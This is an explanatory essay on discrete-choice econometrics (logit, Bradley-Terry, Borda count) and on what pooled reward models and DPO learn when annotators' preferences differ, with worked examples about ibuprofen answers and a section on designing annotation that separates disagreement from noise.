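# What random utility econometrics implies for learning rewards from heterogeneous annotators

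## Background: the choice model inside a reward model

A reward model is a function that scores the responses a language model might give, with higher scores for responses that people like better. Developers usually show an annotator, a person recruited to judge outputs, two responses to the same prompt, record which one the annotator picks, and fit the function to many such picks. They rarely ask people for scores directly. They usually fit a logit, which is a type of random utility model. These models assume that a person picks the option with the highest utility, and that utility has one part that the analyst models and another that the analyst treats as random. Economists began applying the logit to commuting in the early 1970s, and researchers in transport and marketing have used it ever since.

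Those researchers usually studied populations whose members wanted different things, rather than individual commuters, and much of their later work deals with what goes wrong in a logit when preferences differ. Annotators' preferences differ too, but AI developers by default train a pooled reward model, which is one function fitted to everybody's comparisons as if a single person had made them all. Whether the econometric work is useful for training AI systems depends first on how closely the two models match, and for a single comparison they match exactly.

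### From one comparison to the logit

Suppose the prompt asks whether ibuprofen helps with a cold. Response 1 answers in two sentences. Response 2 runs to a page, with dosage limits and warnings. Write the annotator's utility for response j as

Uⱼ = Vⱼ + εⱼ

where Vⱼ is the modelled part. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum of features of the response, such as accuracy, length and warmth, and the weights, β, are the annotator's taste weights. The random part εⱼ collects everything else: a turn of phrase this annotator happens to like, a lapse of attention, a feature nobody thought to measure. The annotator picks response 1 when U₁ is larger than U₂, that is, when ε₂ is smaller than V₁ − V₂ + ε₁. To turn this into a probability, the analyst has to assume something about how ε varies.

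The logit follows from one particular assumption, that the ε's are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a single-peaked curve with a long right tail. Its cumulative probability is

P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−exp(−λt))

The variance of ε is π²/(6λ²), where λ is the scale, so a large λ means little noise. In *Discrete Choice Modeling*, Betancourt (2026) motivates the Gumbel distribution with extreme value theory, where it arises as a limit for the maximum of many random quantities. He acknowledges, however, that its appeal is algebraic, since most alternatives from the same theory give no closed formula for the choice probabilities.

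The algebra is short. Hold ε₁ at some value t. Response 1 then wins with probability exp(−exp(−λ(V₁ − V₂ + t))). Now let z stand for exp(−λt), which turns this into exp(−z·exp(−λ(V₁ − V₂))). When t follows the Gumbel distribution, z follows the exponential distribution with density exp(−z), and averaging over z gives

P(1 over 2) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−z) · exp(−z·exp(−λ(V₁ − V₂))) dz = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(V₁ − V₂)))

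This is the logistic function of the scaled difference in utility. Statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model when the data are paired comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives the same formula for reward models, with a reward r in place of λV. If the modelled utilities differ by one unit, the annotator picks the better response 73% of the time when λ is 1, 88% when λ is 2, and 62% when λ is 0.5.

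Longer lists need no new idea. With J responses on the screen, the exponent in the integral picks up one term for each rival, and the result is

P(i) = exp(λVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λVⱼ)

Econometricians call this the multinomial logit, and machine learning researchers know the function as the softmax. Bierlaire derives it differently in *Derivation of the logit model*. The largest of several independent Gumbel utilities with the same λ is itself a Gumbel utility, so we can replace all of a response's rivals with the best of them and treat the choice from a list as a choice between two. The location of the best rival's utility is the logsum, which economists also use to measure welfare. If an annotator ranks the whole list, the usual extension is the Plackett-Luce model, which treats the ranking as a series of choices, first from all the responses and then from those that remain. For three responses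 with modelled utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and λ at 1, the probabilities of being chosen first are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the probability that the annotator ranks them from highest to lowest modelled utility is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49.

The odds between the first two responses in that example are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, whether or not the third is shown. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), means that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are offered. The standard counterexample is a commuter who can already take a blue bus and is then offered an identical red one.

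### What comparisons leave open

Adding the same constant to every utility leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the choice probabilities stay the same. In reward learning, the constant can differ between prompts, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. A fitted reward of 3 for an answer about ibuprofen and 2 for a poem about autumn is therefore no evidence that anyone prefers the answer. An annotator's general severity cancels in the same way, so someone who dislikes all chatbot prose and someone who enjoys all of it can produce identical comparisons.

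The data also leave the size of utility undetermined. V enters the formula only after multiplication by λ, so doubling every taste weight and halving λ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Bierlaire concludes in a companion note on the scale parameter that the data identify only the products of λ and the taste weights. Analysts therefore set λ to 1 by convention and estimate the products. Bierlaire also warns that the scale still exists even though the data cannot identify it, and that it matters when the model is applied. As λ falls towards zero, both responses become equally likely to be chosen, whatever their quality, and as λ grows without limit, the better response always wins.

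Ratios of taste weights can still be estimated, because λ cancels. Transport planners rely on this to estimate the value of travel time. If a fitted model gives a minute of travel a weight of −0.04 and a dollar of fare a weight of −0.20, travellers would pay 20 cents to save a minute, or $12 to save an hour, however noisy their choices were. For annotators, the equivalent ratio would be how many extra words they accept for one more useful warning. The data don't show how much they care about either in absolute units.

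The convention is harmless with a single chooser, but with several it is a substantive assumption, because some people's choices may be noisier than others'. Betancourt uses one person's noise as the unit and estimates everyone else's relative to it. A pooled reward model omits this step and fixes λ at 1 for everyone.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers use comparisons after a language model has learned to predict text and then to imitate good demonstrations. The standard procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and has two steps. For the first, as Liu and colleagues describe it, developers take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. They then choose the parameters that maximise the average, over all comparisons, of

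ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the response the annotator picked, y_l the one the annotator passed over, and σ the logistic function. This is the log-likelihood of a logit with λ at 1. If only the last layer were free to change, the whole exercise would be a logistic regression on differences in features. The features are where the resemblance to a travel survey ends. A transport analyst enters minutes, fares and transfers and can read off a weight for each, whereas the internal representation in the 7-billion-parameter version of the LLaMA model has 4,096 dimensions, none of them with a name, and training changes the representation itself along with the weights.

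In the second step the language model changes. Reinforcement learning researchers call it the policy, π, and they look for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − κ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting model, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and κ is the KL weight. Without the penalty, training can move the policy towards responses that score well only because of errors in the reward model. Early large systems mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits the size of each update, for this step.

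The objective has an exact solution on paper. For each prompt it equals a constant minus κ times the divergence between π and the distribution

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/κ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is therefore π_opt itself. It has the form of a multinomial logit again, with 1/κ as its scale and the starting model's probabilities as weights. So the two things that comparisons leave open have very different consequences. An arbitrary constant added to all the rewards for a prompt disappears into Z(x) and does no harm. The size of the reward does not disappear. One extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by about 2.7 when κ is 1 and by about 22,000 when κ is 0.1. Had the annotators been twice as consistent, with the same tastes, the fitted reward would have been twice as large, and the optimal policy would have moved as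 if somebody had halved κ.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut through the same equations. Solving the last one for the reward gives

r(x, y) = κ ln(π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + κ ln Z(x)

The term with Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison, and what remains is a logit in the policy's own probabilities:

P(y_w over y_l) = σ(κ ln(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − κ ln(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))

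Developers can now adjust π directly to make the recorded picks as likely as possible, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. The glossary of *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2025 Stanford textbook by Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, defines DPO as maximum likelihood for the Bradley-Terry model, with κ times the log ratio of probabilities as the utility. DPO therefore still uses the choice model and its assumptions about annotators. Liu and colleagues think an explicit reward model can be better when data are scarce or when misspecification is a concern, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. They find DPO most attractive when the policy is flexible enough to capture the preferences by itself.

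As of 2026, human comparisons are one of several training signals. The same survey covers reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the annotator, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. Comparisons remain useful for qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity, where there is no single correct response. Developers also use them to evaluate finished models in arena-style contests. The same logit model can be fitted to an AI judge's choices, but it then describes the judge's tastes instead of the annotators'.

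### Where the model came from

The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the basic idea in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). In one example, an observer compares specimens of handwriting for excellence, and each specimen produces a "discriminal process", an inner reaction that can differ from one occasion to another. Thurstone is the usual source for the version with Gaussian noise. For the Gumbel version, *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) cites another psychologist, Duncan Luce, whose book on individual choice came out in 1959. The economist Daniel McFadden built on both. His *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* circulated as a working paper in November 1972 and appeared in print in 1974.

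The formula already existed, but its derivation from an economic theory of how a population chooses was new, according to the Nobel Prize committee's background paper on the 2000 economics award, which McFadden shared. Psychologists had treated an individual's choice as inherently random, whereas McFadden treated it as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know. V is the utility common to people with the same observed characteristics, and ε is the part specific to the person sampled.

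The distinction hardly matters to a planner who wants to know how many people will take the bus, but it matters when the choices are used to learn a reward. Suppose ten annotators judge the ibuprofen answers once each, and seven pick the short one. Each annotator might have a 70% chance of picking it, or seven might always pick it and the other three never. The fitted difference in reward is ln(7/3), or about 0.85, in both cases. But in the first case the votes for the long answer are noise around a shared taste, while in the second they come from three people whom the short answer serves badly.

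Transport planners had practical reasons to want the model. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine (2002) that the dominant tool in 1970, the gravity model, predicted flows between a city's zones from their size and the travel time between them, but was little help in predicting the effects of changing a bus route or opening a railway. The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) was then under construction around San Francisco, and McFadden's team surveyed travellers before it opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. The team's logit models predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

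McFadden also conceded that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, having overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would still use the bus. Such errors can offset one another in a total. I would not count on that in a reward model, because policy optimisation pushes towards responses whose scores are too high.

Planners also used the models to value travel time. According to *Choice Model P1*, a set of Stanford course slides, an early use in marketing was to predict demand for new products that would be expensive to make, and product designers later used the taste weights to decide which features to include. The logit's main weakness was widely known early on. In the abstract of *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, Wise and Hausman (1978) described the logit as the most widely used method for choices among several alternatives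 and called IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". Researchers spent much of the next 25 years developing models without that restriction. Train (2003) is the standard textbook on these models, including mixed logit, in which taste weights vary across people according to a distribution that the analyst estimates.

### How annotators depart from the model

Liu and colleagues point out that all annotators share one preference mechanism under the standard formula, while real annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. These differences do not all damage the fit in the same way, so it helps to consider them separately.

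Some annotators want different things, so β varies from person to person. One likes the short ibuprofen answer because it is short. Another looks after a parent who takes blood thinners and wants the page of warnings. Neither is making a mistake, and more careful annotation would not make them agree.

Other annotators want the same thing but differ in how reliably they pick it. Given two answers, one with a wrong dosage, a pharmacist will choose the correct one almost every time. A layperson who cares just as much about accuracy might choose it six times in ten. The two have the same taste weights but different λ's. Reward researchers often allow for this with a separate multiplier for each annotator, but the same survey notes that one number is a crude summary of a person who is much more reliable on some kinds of prompt than on others.

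An annotator's preference between two responses can also depend on which other responses are shown. An annotator choosing between a one-line answer and a three-paragraph answer may prefer the one-line answer. When a full-page answer is added, the three-paragraph answer may seem like a reasonable compromise. This changes the odds between the first two responses, which IIA rules out. A dataset that pools annotators may also violate IIA, even if every annotator obeys the logit. According to the conclusion of the Stanford textbook, IIA fails systematically when preferences vary across users.

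The terminology can confuse anyone who reads both literatures. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that the two fields share terms such as "model" and "policy" but mean different things by them. The symbol β is even more confusing, since reward researchers use it both for an annotator's consistency and for the KL weight, and econometricians use it for taste weights.

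| Choice econometrics | Reward learning | Symbol and meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker, respondent | Annotator, labeller, teacher | The person who chooses |
| Alternative | Response, completion | j, or y |
| Choice set | Responses shown for one prompt | The options on offer |
| Systematic or representative utility | Reward | V; the fitted reward r corresponds to λV |
| Attributes | Features, hidden representation | What V depends on |
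| Taste weights | Weights of the reward layer | β; estimated only as the product λβ |
| Scale | Rationality, reliability (often written β) | λ; high when choices are consistent |
| Binary logit | Bradley-Terry model | Choice between two responses |
| Multinomial or conditional logit | Softmax; Plackett-Luce for rankings | Choice from a longer list |
| No direct counterpart | KL weight (written β in DPO) | κ; holds the policy near its starting model |

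## What one pooled reward model learns when annotators differ

Even if every annotator's choices follow a logit exactly and annotators differ only in taste, their pooled choices generally don't follow a logit based on some average of their rewards.

Three answers to the ibuprofen question are enough to show this. With λ at 1, everyone prefers the two-sentence answer to a bare "yes" by 3 units of utility. Half the annotators prefer the full page to the two-sentence answer by 3 units, and the other half prefer the two-sentence answer by 3 units. In the pooled data, the two-sentence answer therefore beats the bare "yes" with log-odds of 3, and the page ties with the two-sentence answer, with log-odds of 0. Log-odds in a logit are differences in reward, so a single logit must add these two and predict log-odds of 3 for the page against the bare "yes", a win rate of 95%. The page actually wins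 75% of the time, because half the annotators nearly always choose it and the other half, who find the two equally good, choose it half the time.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses cycles to prove the general point that a pooled logit is usually misspecified, even when a logit is the right model of each individual. In three separate comparisons, the first response might beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. This cycle is exactly as likely as the one in the opposite direction under a single logit, but usually not under a mixture of two.

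### The closest logit

Maximum likelihood still returns an answer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out which one. Enough anonymous comparisons establish a win rate for each pair of responses that people compared. The loss that developers minimise then equals a constant plus a multiple of

average over compared pairs of KL(true win rate ‖ predicted win rate)

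where each pair counts as often as it appears in the data. The fit therefore converges to the logit whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones. If some logit reproduces every win rate, the frequencies don't matter in the limit, because the divergence can be zero everywhere. If none does, the fit is a compromise, and the frequencies decide where the errors go.

In the ibuprofen example, with equal numbers of each comparison, the closest logit predicts that the two-sentence answer beats the bare "yes" 87% of the time (the true rate is 95%) and that the page beats the bare "yes" 83% of the time (the true rate is 75%). It also predicts that the two-sentence answer beats the page 58% of the time, although the annotators split evenly. If nobody had compared the page with the bare "yes", the model would have fitted the other two comparisons perfectly, including the tie between the two-sentence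 answer and the page.

More data do not remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues simulated one set of preferences that a logit could represent and another that it couldn't, with the same closest logit for both. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards were near that common target in both cases, but the average error in predicted win rates was 2.8 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second. They also judge whether a logit is suitable by how the data were produced. It is appropriate if, for a given prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently, and suspect if, for example, someone produced each winner by editing the loser.

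### Average utility as a yardstick

A model can predict choices about as well as any logit could and still rank responses badly. In most of the work on pooled rewards, the standard for judging a ranking is average utility, the utility of a response averaged across people.

Not everyone accepts average utility as the standard. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Shirali and colleagues, who use average utility throughout, call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question. Averaging also assumes that one person's unit of utility is comparable with another's, and anonymous comparisons cannot in general identify the average. This section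 uses average utility as a benchmark because it counts how much people care, which is the information that a pooled fit handles worst.

### Shrinkage

Econometricians studied a closely related problem in the 1980s. If a choice depends on two unrelated qualities and the analyst records only one, the estimated coefficient on the recorded quality shrinks towards zero in a logit or probit. In a linear regression, it would still be right on average.

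Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, credits the argument to Yatchew and Griliches (1985), in *Specification Error in Probit Models*. It follows from the fact that choices identify taste weights only relative to the noise. The omitted quality becomes part of the noise, the noise grows, and the estimated weights fall. With λ at 1, the difference between two Gumbel terms has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. If the omitted part of the utility difference has variance v, the remaining weights shrink by a factor of about

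1/√(1 + v/3.29)

Cramer tested this with simulated samples of 3,000 choices in which v was also 3.29, so the formula gives 0.70. The estimated weight fell to 0.66 of its true value when the omitted quality followed a normal distribution, and to 0.61 when it took just two values, each half the time. Both figures are below 0.70 because the enlarged noise is no longer logistic. Cramer found the results reassuring on the whole, because omitting the quality preserves the relative sizes of the remaining weights. It also preserves the average effect of a recorded quality on the choice probabilities, which was 0.129 whether or not the other quality was omitted.

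Taste variation has a similar effect. Suppose people prefer response A to response B by 1 unit on average, but the difference is normally distributed across people with a standard deviation of 2. About 69% of people then lean towards A. If everyone had the average taste, A would win 73% of comparisons, with log-odds of 1. With varied tastes, A's win rate is the average of the logistic function over the distribution of tastes. Numerical integration gives about 65%, or log-odds of 0.61. A standard approximation divides the mean difference by √(1 + πs²/8), where s is the standard deviation, and gives log-odds of 0.62. The pooled model therefore learns a preference about 0.6 times as strong as the average one.

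Cramer's reassurance only partly applies to annotators. His omitted variable adds the same amount of noise to every choice, so it shrinks the whole reward uniformly. That would be easy to correct, because it acts like a larger KL weight, which developers tune anyway. But differences in taste add more noise to some comparisons than to others, so the pooled model gives less weight to a quality annotators disagree about than to one they agree on, even when both have the same average value. For example, if all annotators value accuracy equally but disagree about warmth, the log-odds are compressed for two responses that differ in warmth but not for two that differ only in accuracy.

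### Whose tastes count

In the normal case the pooled log-odds are too small but have the right sign. When the disagreement is lopsided, the sign can be wrong as well. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer B by 5. A's share of the choices is

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 ≈ 0.514

so A wins 51% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. Average utility favours B, by 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8. Making the minority's preference stronger would not help. Even if the 30% preferred B by 500 units, A would still win 51% of the time, because the majority's choices alone are enough.

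Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical example in which a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who mostly come from well-off families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but does much greater harm to the students who needed the grant to afford college.

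Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, derive a general formula for this distortion. Let X be the difference in features between two responses, and let each person choose according to a logit with taste weights β and λ at 1. Call the pooled estimate b. At the maximum of the likelihood, the pooled model has to match the observed choices on average, feature by feature:

average of σ(b·X)X = average of σ(β·X)X

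Both averages run over comparisons, and the one on the right also runs over people. Now assume that X follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Stein's lemma, an integration by parts for normal variables, turns the average of σ(β·X)X into Σβ times the average of σ′(β·X), where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. Applying it to both sides and cancelling Σ leaves

b × (a positive number) = average over people of w(β)β

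w(β) = average over comparisons of σ′(β·X)

The slope σ′ equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability that this person picks the first response, and this is also the variance of their choice. The pooled estimate therefore points in the direction of a weighted average of people's tastes, with each person weighted by the average variance of their choices. The weight is near its maximum of 0.25 for someone who is close to indifferent and near zero for someone who strongly prefers one response in almost every comparison.

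People with extremely strong preferences still influence the fit, although the authors conclude that it ignores them. In the authors' own formula, the small weight w multiplies a large β. If the features have unit variance, w is about 0.21 for a person whose taste weights have length 1 and about 0.075 for a person whose taste weights have length 5. The second person's tastes are five times as strong but pull on the estimate only 1.8 times as hard. As tastes grow stronger still, that ratio levels off at about 1.9, as one would expect when the most anyone can do is vote the same way every time. Strong preferences therefore count least per unit of utility.

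The ceiling alone can distort the result, even if tastes vary symmetrically around their average. In a counterexample from the same paper, half the population has taste weights of 2 and −1 on two features, say accuracy and warmth, and the other half has 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 and 0, so warmth should earn nothing. But the people who dislike warmth also care a lot about accuracy, which makes their choices more predictable and lowers their weight in the formula to 0.14, against 0.21 for the others. As a result, the pooled model's weight on warmth is 23% of its weight on accuracy. The paper's remedy, the sign estimator, changes the loss function. In the paper's simulations, which used personas played by a language model, the standard fit was 63 degrees away from the average taste weights.

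### The ranking is a Borda count

The weighting formula requires Gaussian features, but Siththaranjan and colleagues used no features. They gave each response its own free score and found that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the pooled fit orders responses by Borda count, the probability that a random person prefers a response to a random alternative from the dataset.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the maximum of the likelihood, a small change in the score of response y cannot improve the fit. This requires

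average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y over z)

where z is a random alternative. The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r(y), and it is the same function for every response. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher reward. The equation itself is old. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that a logit had generated the data. What matters for reward learning is that the ordering holds without that assumption. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO, where the trained policy raises the probability of responses, relative to the starting model, in the order of their Borda counts.

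When annotators choose without noise, a response's Borda count is the average, over annotators, of its percentile in each person's own ranking. Someone who puts a response in their top 1% contributes the same whether they love it or find it only a little better than the rest. If a person's utilities roughly follow a bell curve, percentiles change little with utility at either extreme, so the Borda count loses most of the differences in utility among very good responses and among very bad ones.

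The same mathematics applies to any unrecorded influence on the labels, and Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a case where they knew the influence. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged half the pairs by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on the whole, then tested them on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher for 52% of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 4%, and the pooled model for 25%. The pooled model was also 68% accurate at judging helpfulness, compared with 73% for the model trained on helpfulness alone. The experiment shows that pooling conflicting labels measurably worsens a reward model's judgments, although the conflict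 here was between two sets of instructions rather than two kinds of people.

The Borda count can fail to pick an option that would beat every other head to head, a well-known fault that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists. Suppose three annotators out of five rank A first, B second and C third, while the other two rank B first, C second and A last. A beats each rival by three votes to two, but B has the highest Borda count because all five annotators put it above C. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the pooled ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility even when a majority agrees with average utility on every pair.

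### The effect of the other responses

B owes its victory in that example to the presence of C. The Borda count of a response depends on what else is in the dataset, and Shirali and colleagues show how little it can take to change the outcome. In their example two equally large groups judge three responses:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
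| Utility for group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Win rate against response 3 | 57% | 52% | – |

Response 2 beats response 1 head to head by a fraction of a percentage point, but response 1 does better against response 3 than response 2 does. When response 3 makes up 2% of the alternatives in the dataset, and the other two share the rest equally, the pooled model ranks response 2 first. At 4% it ranks response 1 first. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, and average utility favours response 2 in both. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not change the rankings, since the calculation already assumes an unlimited number. The ranking also depends on how consistently annotators choose. If the three responses are equally common, response 1 ranks first when λ is 1 and response 2 ranks first when λ is 0.5.

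Pukdee and colleagues found the same dependence on frequencies in the loss. In a travel survey, the analyst usually knows which routes a commuter could have taken, so the list of alternatives reflects the commuter's real options. The alternatives in a preference dataset are whatever responses someone happened to sample from a language model.

In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users get utility 4 from long summaries, 1 from medium ones and 0 from short ones. Another third get 4 from short summaries, 1 from medium and 0 from long. The last third get 1 from medium summaries and 0 from the others. Average utility is 1.33 for both short and long summaries and 1 for medium ones. The pooled model nevertheless ranks medium summaries first, because two of the three groups mildly prefer medium to short and two mildly prefer medium to long. Medium summaries win only 50.3%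 of their comparisons with either alternative, so a policy would have to optimise hard against this reward before users noticed.

The researchers used Pew Research Center surveys to test whether such reversals occur outside constructed examples. One question asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They divided respondents into Republicans, Democrats and others, estimated each group's utilities from how often it chose each answer, and calculated what a pooled model would learn from comparisons between the answers. When all answers are equally common in the data, the pooled model ranks "not too likely" first, although it is every group's second or third choice, but "not at all likely" has the highest average utility. A moderate change in how often each answer appears is enough to change which answer the pooled model ranks first.

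They repeated the exercise for 1,519 questions. Some change in the frequencies could alter the pooled ranking in 306 of them, and the top answer in 136. The instability therefore isn't confined to contrived numbers, but these figures are weak evidence about reward models because people who answer a survey report on themselves rather than recommend a response for everyone. The method also treats all disagreement within a party as noise, so it may understate how much people differ.

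### When pooling does little harm

On most of the Pew questions, the pooled ranking agreed with average utility. Shirali and colleagues suggest that the groups often answered alike, which would have left little for pooling to distort. Annotators presumably also agree on many prompts, such as questions about dosage, where nearly everyone wants the correct answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled model also ranks responses by average utility when people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response. The distribution must also meet a mild regularity condition, which ordinary distributions such as the normal satisfy. These assumptions suit idiosyncratic reactions, such as one reader happening to like a phrase that another doesn't, but they describe taste heterogeneity badly. A person who likes warmth more than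 average will like all warm responses more than average, so the departures are correlated across responses and largest for the warmest ones.

Aouad and colleagues give a condition that allows tastes over features to differ. When the features are independent Gaussians with equal variance, the pooled estimate has the right direction if, among people who care equally about what the population values on average, each person who leans one way on other matters is matched by another who leans equally far the other way. The accuracy and warmth example fails this condition because everyone who cares a lot about accuracy also dislikes warmth. Such correlations seem likely among real annotators. An expert in a subject probably cares more about accuracy than a layperson does, and may well want less hand-holding too.

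### In defence of the Borda count

Some people would see the departures from average utility, treated so far as errors, as a virtue. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broad acceptance over strong support, so it tends to choose a response that no large group strongly objects to and to rank polarising ones lower. That is a reasonable aim for a chatbot that has to give millions of people the same answer, and on this view the medium-length summary is a sensible compromise. The usual objection is that the rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones, and people who find chatbot prose dull may see it as an example.

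Limiting each person's influence also has advantages. Average utility gives the most say to whoever has the strongest preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme could be dangerous. Someone with an extreme desire to see one group insulted would count for a great deal in an average of utilities, but only as one voter in a Borda count. Borda count also avoids comparing one person's utility with another's, which no one knows how to do from choices alone. However, annotators can still gain by misreporting which response they prefer, for instance by ranking the closest rival to their favourite last.

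The defence is stronger for the voting rule than for the reward models developers train, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while the set of responses in a preference dataset is arbitrary. Many developers also take a majority vote among the annotators of each pair before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win and ignores the size of each majority.

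The theorem also assumes that each response's score can be set independently of the others, which is not true of any real reward model. Under this assumption, if all annotators prefer one response to another, the preferred one gets the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this guarantee can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as it is when developers train only the last layer. The same weights score every response, so fitting the comparisons on which annotators disagree can shift the weights enough to reverse a preference that all annotators share.

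## Collecting comparisons that show why annotators disagree

Developers usually collect one forced choice per question and discard the annotator's identity. This loses most of the information about why people disagree, and no model fitted afterwards can recover it, so developers need to decide what to ask before they choose a model.

Econometricians judge a planned dataset by what it would identify. Data identify a quantity if unlimited data of the same kind would leave only one possible value for it. If two different populations would produce identical data, no estimator can distinguish them, however many annotators the developer hires. Identification is only a minimum requirement, because it ignores sampling error.

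### What anonymous picks leave undetermined

When seven in ten annotators pick the short ibuprofen answer, each may have a 70% chance of picking it, or 70% may always pick it and the rest never. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out every kind of population that could have produced a given share of picks. They consider one prompt with two responses at a time and assume that each annotator has stable probabilities of preferring the first, preferring the second or having no strict preference. "No strict preference" covers ties, refusals and pairs the annotator can't compare. If the interface forces a pick, an annotator without a preference chooses either response with equal probability. This setup doesn't require utilities or a logit.

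Score a preference for the first response as +1, for the second as −1, and no preference as 0. Three numbers then describe the population:

- μ, the average score, which gives the direction of preference;
- τ, the lasting disagreement, which is the variance across annotators of each person's own average score;
- α, the share of judgements with no strict preference.

Anonymous forced picks identify only μ, because the share of picks for the first response is (1 + μ)/2. The other two can take any non-negative values that satisfy

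α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

A 70% share means that μ is 0.4, so τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84 and α anything from 0 to 0.6. The share could come from a shared tendency or a firm split, or from four in ten people preferring the short answer while the other six see no difference and choose at random. A developer would want to average out the noise if the tendency is shared, consider personalised rewards if the split is firm, and ask a better question if most people are choosing at random. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test that uses anonymous picks to distinguish two such populations must be wrong at least half the time about one of them.

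The assumption that undecided annotators flip a fair coin is optimistic. If 20% of annotators are undecided and always click the response on the left, while the rest split evenly, the left response wins 60% of the time and even the estimate of μ is wrong. Showing the responses in random order fixes this if the habit concerns position, but not if undecided annotators default to the longer response.

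### Asking the same person twice

Repeated questions separate lasting disagreement from noise. Let p be the probability that a particular annotator picks response A on a particular question, and let p̄ be its average over annotators. Two different annotators disagree with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄). One annotator who answers the question twice, independently each time, gives two different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaging that over annotators and subtracting gives

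disagreement between annotators − disagreement with oneself = 2(average of p² − p̄²) = 2 Var(p)

An annotator's average score is 2p − 1, so τ equals 4 Var(p), and the gap is τ/2. If half the annotators pick A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, two randomly chosen annotators disagree half the time, but one annotator asked twice gives different answers only 18% of the time.

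| Annotators' probabilities of picking A | Disagreement between annotators | Disagreement with oneself | Gap | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Everyone 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The last row could describe pharmacists and laypeople who all prefer the answer with the correct dosage but differ in how reliably they spot the error in the other one. τ is positive even though everyone tends to choose the same answer, so lasting disagreement doesn't prove that people's tastes differ. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that it can also come from stable differences in how people read the instructions.

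The formula also assumes that an annotator's second answer is independent of the first. Suppose every annotator answers by tossing a coin, but remembers and copies the first answer in 40% of repeats. The rate at which annotators disagree with themselves falls from 0.50 to 0.30, and the analyst wrongly estimates τ at 0.40. Spacing the repeats over several days, asking other questions in between and swapping the order of the two responses should reduce copying. But if the gap is long, annotators may change their answers because they have learned something, and the analyst will mistake this for noise.

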